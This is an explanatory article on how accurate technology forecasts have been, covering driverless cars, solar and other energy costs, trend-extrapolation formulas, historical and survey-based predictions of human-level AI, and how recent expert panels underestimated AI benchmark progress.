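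| 2016 | Ford: a car with no steering wheel or pedals will be in commercial ride service in 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its driving system, in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft: private car ownership will all but end in major American cities by 2025 | Private ownership remained normal |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla: more than a million robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

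Brin was right if a trial ride with an employee at the wheel counts, but three years too early if ordinary passengers must be able to hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Zimmer's forecast was the boldest because it concerned what driverless cars would do to cities, and it failed completely. In 2026 Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but nearly all cars on the road still need a human driver.

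Most of these four famous predictions are remembered because they failed. Together they show that prominent people in the industry expected too much too soon, but not how common that error was. They also don't show how sure the forecasters were, since none included a probability.

### Solar power

Most of the evidence on solar power concerns cost, but an error about cost is often also an error about timing. If solar power falls to a given price in 2015 and the forecast was 2030, the forecast was 15 years too late.

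In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 specialists about the future price of solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. Their answers suggested that some type of module would very likely cost $1.20 per watt of capacity by 2030. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the price was already $0.82 by 2013. Only seven of the 18 thought a price of $0.30 by 2030 was more likely than not, and manufacturers were selling modules for less than that by the early 2020s. This does not prove any one expert wrong, but most of the group had doubted a price that was reached years before 2030.

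Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident about the future cost and performance of technologies, with too many outcomes falling outside the ranges they forecast. In one of their cases, seven experts estimated in 2009–10 what solar power would cost in 2030. By 2019 the cost was already below the lowest values that experts in the group had given. Their ranges were too narrow, and they expected progress too late.

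The most systematic comparison is by Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied six energy technologies that had both expert estimates and a record of actual costs. They also made forecasts with four simple models that extended past trends, using either time or the amount of equipment installed. They compared both kinds of forecast with costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast date.

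Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. For 2030 costs, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Both results suggest that the experts were too sure.

Both the experts and the models were too pessimistic about costs. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, one of the study's authors says that the middle forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. If each forecast were as likely to be too high as too low, at least five of six would be too high about 11 per cent of the time. The six technologies are also a weaker test than six independent ones would be,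 because the same policies and market forces pushed down costs across the energy sector. The authors warn against concluding that models will beat experts in most cases.

Large computer models of energy and the economy did even worse on solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections, made by nine teams, of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and were all below 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, a rate of 2.6 per cent would have cut the cost by 23 per cent and a rate of 6 per cent by 46 per cent, but it fell by about 80 per cent.

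All 2,905 projections missed in the same direction, but they were not fully independent, because each of the nine teams ran many scenarios. Modellers call these results "projections" because they do not intend them as predictions. Policymakers still use such figures to estimate what cutting emissions will cost, so the error mattered. One cause was that modellers set a minimum cost, assuming that actual costs could never fall below it. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these minimums, and they knew of no evidence for imposing them.

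Fear of ridicule may also make forecasters cautious. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 per cent fall in prices within ten years, although solar prices had already fallen that fast. He added that prices might still stop falling. Solar prices had risen slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, a key material, had become much more expensive.

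Forecasters underestimated progress in wind power and batteries too. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind costs fell far more in the five years after a 2015 survey than the surveyed experts had predicted. A new survey in 2020 produced cost forecasts for 2050 that were half as high as those from 2015. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts, made for studies of electric trucks, that pointed to a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached roughly that price in 2024.

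Energy experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The forecasts therefore erred in opposite directions for two ways of generating electricity that both came into use in the late 1950s.

### How to extrapolate a trend

The models that did better in Meng and colleagues' comparison extrapolate from past progress. Farmer and Lafond show how to do this and how to calculate how far off the forecast might be. Their method uses the latest cost, its average rate of change, and how much individual years have departed from that average.

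The first step is to take the logarithm of the cost in each year, which turns equal percentage falls into equal steps. The model then treats the logarithm, y, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. For solar modules μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10 per cent a year. The yearly shocks have a standard deviation, K, of 0.15, so it is not unusual for the price to hardly move in a year, or to fall by a fifth.

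To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ years of drift. A conventional trend line would assume that the price returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If the forecaster has estimated the drift from m past yearly changes, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, should be

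$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from small errors in the estimated drift, which add little to the forecast error after one year but a lot after 20. More past data reduces this term. The fraction in front accounts for K also being estimated, and it is close to 1 unless m is small.

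Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by pretending to stand at various dates in the past. Using only the six most recent years of data each time, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, then compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. One explanation is that good years tend to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, so shocks cancel out less often. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. If A stands for τ + τ²/m, the bracket in the first formula, the variance of the forecast error becomes

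$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[A\left(1+\theta^2+2\theta\,\frac{m-1}{m}\right)-2\theta\right]$$

For example, a forecast made in 2013 of the price of solar modules in 2030 would start from $0.82 per watt, have a horizon of 17 years and use 33 past yearly changes. Seventeen years of drift multiply the price by e to the power of −1.7, or 0.18, which gives a middle forecast of $0.15. The term in large square brackets is 66.2, so the variance is 1.07 and the standard deviation is 1.03. Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by 7.9, so the 95 per cent range is $0.02 to $1.18.

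The same calculation for nearer dates shows how quickly the range widens.

| Year forecast from 2013 | Middle forecast, 2013 dollars per watt | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

According to the forecast, modules will very probably be cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, but there is about a 5 per cent chance that they will cost at least as much. A forecaster who extended the trend to $0.15 and gave only that price would have been overconfident even if the trend was right.

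In an earlier forecast of this kind, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used data up to 2009 to predict that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large solar plants that year at 5.7 cents. This is only one forecast, but the large energy models used much more elaborate calculations and did far worse.

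The choice of technologies in this test probably makes extrapolation look safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and many had records of less than 20 years. The test therefore shows how well extrapolation works for technologies that turn out to keep improving.

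Even among these 53 technologies, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, although there were fewer long forecasts to test. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, progress was faster than the trend, so extrapolation can err in either direction. For a technology with little history, the forecast also depends on whose experience is included. *The structure of technological learning* finds that, for machines that split water to make hydrogen, different defensible assumptions about how manufacturers learn from each other lead to very different projected costs, even with the same rate of learning.

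### Confident pessimism

Some experts have been certain that a technology was impossible, or at least decades away, shortly before it arrived. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that developing a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later admitted he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor, and in 1951 a reactor generated electricity.

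People chose these examples because the experts were wrong. They rarely repeat the remarks of those who doubted perpetual motion machines, or who said in 1955 that fusion would take more than 20 years. Some expectations were also correct, such as the view in 1964 that a moon landing was a few years away. Wise's study is a better guide than any collection of quotations because it covered both failed and successful predictions, and it gives no reason to think that pessimists in general did worse than optimists.

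The solar forecasts are stronger evidence of confident pessimism, since the experts gave their ranges before anyone knew the outcome. They are also open to selection bias, because researchers may have looked closely at solar power after it surprised forecasters.

Confident pessimism can also be inconsistent. Some scientists say that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, and then insist that a particular one is more than 50 years away. If they know so little, they should allow for its coming soon as well as very late. This argument is sound, but it applies only to forecasters whose pessimism rests on ignorance, and some have good reasons for ruling out early dates. For example, anyone who knew in July 2026 that ITER's last section would not be in place for about a year could safely say that the reactor would not run that autumn. Rutherford had no comparable schedule for nuclear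 power. He had studied the methods available to him and correctly found them hopeless as a source of power, but he did not allow enough for a new one.

### Why the errors differ

The most obvious difference between solar and fusion power is that solar modules had a price to extrapolate. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and forecasters could track the price as it fell over decades. Fusion researchers could track the temperature and density of their plasmas, but they could not use those figures to work out what a power station would cost or how often it would break down. But a technology with a price history does not necessarily get cheaper. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Their examples include capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which has not become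 cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

Mass production may explain why some costs keep falling. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* attributes solar power's progress to panels that are simple, modular and easy to copy in large numbers. A factory that makes millions of panels can try an improvement on one batch and use it on the next. ITER's builders, by contrast, are assembling a single vessel from nine sections, and a fault in the pipes delayed them by years. Meng and colleagues' models also forecast lower costs in 2030 for the more modular technologies.

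Researchers have tried to turn this difference into a forecasting method. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised, instead of estimating future costs. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast costs will fall. When the method's developers checked it on solar panels, onshore wind and another type of solar plant, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The result is promising, but the developers already knew how those three technologies had turned out.

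When a technology still needs a breakthrough, that is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. Solar cells already worked when they powered a satellite in 1958, and they mostly needed to become better and cheaper. Useful fusion power still required solutions that nobody had, and it has taken longer than forecasters expected. Flight and nuclear fission also needed breakthroughs, but they arrived earlier than people expected.

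Safety demands are a better explanation for delay, at least for driverless cars. A car can look nearly finished in a demonstration on a quiet road when most of the remaining work concerns rare and dangerous events. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to run them for about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Companies can learn something sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but a forecaster who judged progress by how well the cars handled ordinary traffic was bound to underestimate the wait. Solar panel makers, by contrast, could sell early versions and improve them, because a faulty panel seldom kills anyone.

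Infrastructure explains less of the difference between these cases. Driverless cars use existing roads, and solar and fusion power can feed existing grids, though a grid that relies heavily on solar needs storage or other plants for the night. Size seems to matter more. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that small technologies such as solar panels and heat pumps can spread faster than large central plants because each purchase costs less and carries less risk. It also warns that their growth is particularly hard to project because it depends on many conditions that vary between countries.

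These explanations are hard to test separately. Solar panels had a price trend, were made on production lines, needed no breakthrough and posed little danger, while fusion power differed in nearly all these respects. Nuclear fission had working reactors and paying customers by the late 1950s, yet forecasters kept underestimating its cost for decades.

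## Has human-level AI always been predicted for twenty years ahead?

Critics say that human-level AI, like fusion power, has always been twenty years away. About a third of the dated predictions that researchers have collected fit that description. Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 do not, because the expected time remaining has fallen by much more than the number of years that have passed.

### The first predictions

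One of the earliest dated predictions about AI looked 50 years ahead. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass for human about 30 per cent of the time in a test of conversation.

Five years later, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They listed several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

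According to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the Dartmouth proposal was wildly inaccurate but would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages, and they divided the problem sensibly into parts. Computers could already do mathematics that only very able people could manage, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Still, the organisers had reason to be more cautious. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so expecting such machines to think meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

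The organisers gave no date for human-level AI, and "a significant advance" is too vague to score. Two well-known predictions from the 1960s are clearer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither prediction had come true by its deadline, which was 1985 for Simon and, on any ordinary reading of "generation", about 2000 at the latest for Minsky.

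The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus erred in a different way, by being too sure about what would never work. In 1965 he wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy. He had noticed that early successes led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade. He also saw that the ambiguity of human language would be a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues find this astonishingly prescient for an outsider with no known experience of AI. But Dreyfus went on to suggest that computers might be close to their limits, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess and translate most passages well enough to follow, and they now hold fluent conversations.

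Simon and Minsky may not have been typical even in their own time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll by the researcher Donald Michie of people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years. Armstrong and colleagues cite the poll as one piece of evidence that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field. If so, published AI forecasts will seem more optimistic than most researchers were.

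### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each timeline to a single year so that they could compare them.

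Armstrong converted each prediction to a single date himself. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He left dates for partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, unchanged, reasoning that the list contained about as many of one kind as of the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a final deadline.

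This procedure makes the dates comparable but discards nearly all information about how confident the predictors were. It treats someone who said "some time between 2020 and 2080" the same as someone who was certain of 2050.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) were for AI to arrive 16 to 25 years later. The same was true of 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these had a similar range of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They found no tendency for people to expect AI just before the end of their own lives.

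The predictions clustered modestly around twenty years ahead, with nearly two-thirds falling outside the cluster. Predictions commonly differed from one another by 50 years. The comparison with failed predictions is weak evidence because it relies on bar charts looking similar, and one of the charts had only 15 entries.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data did not record who was an expert. The data had eight columns recording how a person had arrived at a prediction, one of which was labelled "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the supposed numbers of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

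The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said, but not experts who used a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Those duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other entries were also misclassified. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that people who cited reasons gave much the same dates as people who appealed to authority.

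Armstrong then supplied new figures, grouped by the predictors' occupation. "AGI researchers" work on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, while most AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
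| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, perhaps because people who think the goal is near are more likely to work on it. Among AI researchers, predictions of more than 75 years were almost as common as predictions of 10 to 25 years.

Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency also looks weaker than it did at first, since 36 per cent of all predictions fell within a ten-year span in the original count but within a fifteen-year span in the new one. The two counts may not have used the same entries, because Grace's team had edited the dataset. The correction does not change the finding that predictors disagreed widely, because measuring disagreement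 does not require knowing who was an expert.

A forecast of human-level AI within twenty years can be reasonable even if it is repeated for decades. Suppose that human-level AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is then always about 50 per cent, so a forecaster could give even odds in 1960, 1980 and 2000 and be well calibrated each time. There would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three forecasts missed. If the correct probability had been 90 per cent each time, the chance of three misses would have been one in a thousand. Repeated misses are therefore much stronger evidence against predictors who sounded certain, as Simon did, than against those who gave even odds.

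### Has the date kept receding?

Surveys are a better test than published predictions because the researchers who answer them didn't have to volunteer a forecast in public. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Most ask when there will be "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that no major disaster interrupts science.

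AI Impacts combines the respondents' probabilities into a single curve. The table shows the year that curve reaches 50 per cent.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The first two dates come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which gives the 2022 result as 2060. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 survey until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives that survey's results.

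Respondents in 2024 predicted human-level AI for 2042, whereas a constant wait of 45 years would have put it in 2069. The predicted date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, so the wait shortened by roughly the time that had passed. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of that change. Changes to the questions do not, since *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes them as nearly identical to the earlier ones.

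Surveys by other researchers fit less neatly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. They collected their answers in 2012 and 2013, before AI Impacts' first survey, which gave a date more than a decade later. The gap is more likely to reflect a difference in who was asked than a change in forecasts over time. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts 72 from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only 29 from a list of the most cited AI researchers. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates, as they had in Armstrong's table.

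*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 whose participants collectively gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, 41 years ahead. Some participants had also answered in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. This is one sign that the same people push their forecasts later over time, but the group was so small that the shift could easily be due to chance.

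Changes in who answers may also account for part of the later trend. The 2016 survey went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, while the latest drew on six conferences and journals. Only about 10 per cent of those invited to the latest survey replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, warns that surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential. But Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. If those employees expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, a survey of the whole field would give an earlier date.

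The shrinking wait rules out the simplest complaint, that the forecast is always the same number of years ahead. It also suggests that researchers in 2016 and 2022 expected human-level AI too late, judged by their own later forecasts. But it does not show that the forecasts are accurate, because researchers could all be moving towards the wrong date. Their latest answer, 18 years, is also within the range that made critics suspicious. If researchers still say 18 years in the 2030s, the critics will have a much better case.

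### Current estimates

The newest large set of expert forecasts gives a later date than AI Impacts' latest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Panel members forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

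The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' middle date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' middle date, on the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), a 50 per cent chance by the late 2050s and a 60 per cent chance by 2065. These estimates are approximate because they combine the median answers to separate questions.

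Other recent estimates are much earlier. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent of them thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must have believed that the breakthrough had already happened or would happen within five years. The poll is too small to outweigh the larger surveys, but it shows how much an easier definition of AGI can bring the date forward.

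| Forecasters | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers, 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Even odds by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
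| Cybernews's 103 researchers, 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | About two-thirds say within five years or already |
| The blog Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI is intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | Even odds by 2034 |

Definitions cannot explain all these differences. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work such as plumbing and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as people, yet its experts gave the later date. Its requirement that machines beat the top tenth of professionals is harder to meet, and a panel may be slow to agree that AGI has arrived. Still, part of the gap probably comes from who answered.

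### How a change of wording moves the date

AI Impacts accidentally provided a much cleaner test of the researchers' confidence. Some participants in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had to say when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and others when "full automation of labor" would, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job.

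In 2016 the respondents gave even odds of full automation within 122 years, by 2138, which was 77 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2024 results the date was 2098 and the gap was 56 years. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way of asking may both contribute. People who think about occupations may picture surgeons and carpenters, and so remember obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Some may also have considered when employers would replace their workers, although they were supposed to consider only what machines could do.

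Whether the predicted date seems to recede also depends on the question asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved two years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later, to 2164. In the 2023 survey, the full automation date moved 48 years earlier. Someone who had seen only the first two results for full automation would have concluded that the date was receding, but from 2016 to 2024 the predicted wait became shorter on both questions.

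News reports usually quote only the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that leaving out the answers about full automation biased its main forecast. If the two groups' answers counted equally in the latest survey, the date for even odds would fall between 2042 and 2098.

Misreporting a forecasting question can mislead readers as much as wording it badly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average expert answered 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures differ because a forecaster could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

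These wording effects suggest that most researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Anyone who claims to be 90 per cent sure that human-level AI will arrive in a particular decade is therefore probably overconfident, whether that decade is the 2030s or the 2090s. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date experts agree on is probably overconfident too.

Experts spread their probabilities over a much wider range of dates than the headlines suggest. AI Impacts' combined forecast from 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. But a combined forecast can be wide even if every individual is overconfident. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2090, the average would look cautious, although at least half of them would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are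 more reassuring because they describe the median expert, who, even assuming that AGI arrives this century, leaves a 50 per cent chance that it will come before 2039 or after 2065. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts AGI much sooner but also gives a fairly wide range, with a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2045.

Such ranges may still be too narrow, or centred on the wrong decade, and nobody can score them until more of the dates have passed. Shorter-term forecasts have not yet shown whether people with earlier or later timelines are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

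## How well have recent AI forecasts done?

It is too early to score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2022. Large panels of experts and superforecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Some company leaders and enthusiasts expected it to improve faster than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

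In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results.

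| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (mathematics contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

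The probability assigned to an outcome is the chance forecasters gave it before it happened. For a test score, this naturally means the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached, because any exact score is very unlikely. For example, if a forecaster thought there was a 9 per cent chance that the best score would be 70 or more, and the best model then scored 70, she had assigned that outcome 9 per cent.

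Four such results are harder to attribute to bad luck than one. They were not independent, because better language models raise scores on many tests at once. But the chance of all four could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3 per cent on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6 per cent on the experts'. If the results had been independent, it would have been about 3 in 100,000 and 1 in 500 respectively. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four may not be typical.

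*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier group of forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, with the true scores falling far out in the upper tail of their predictions. The writer and experts the writer had spoken to expected too little progress as well.

Outside AI, the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

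So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect greater optimism as much as greater knowledge. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

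Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule benefited from questions about rare events that did not occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

### The expert panel since 2025

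The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has also underestimated AI on several tests. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

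That score looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that AI could already solve. Even so, the median expert had expected AI to take five years to score that high.

The panel's forecasts of task length also look too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a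 result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In a broader assessment published in late October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with later results. He predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

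Grading forecasts before their deadline can reveal only those that were too low. Because a record score can rise but not fall, a forecast for December can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The forecasts already beaten did underestimate progress, but they may make up a smaller share of the total once all the results are in.

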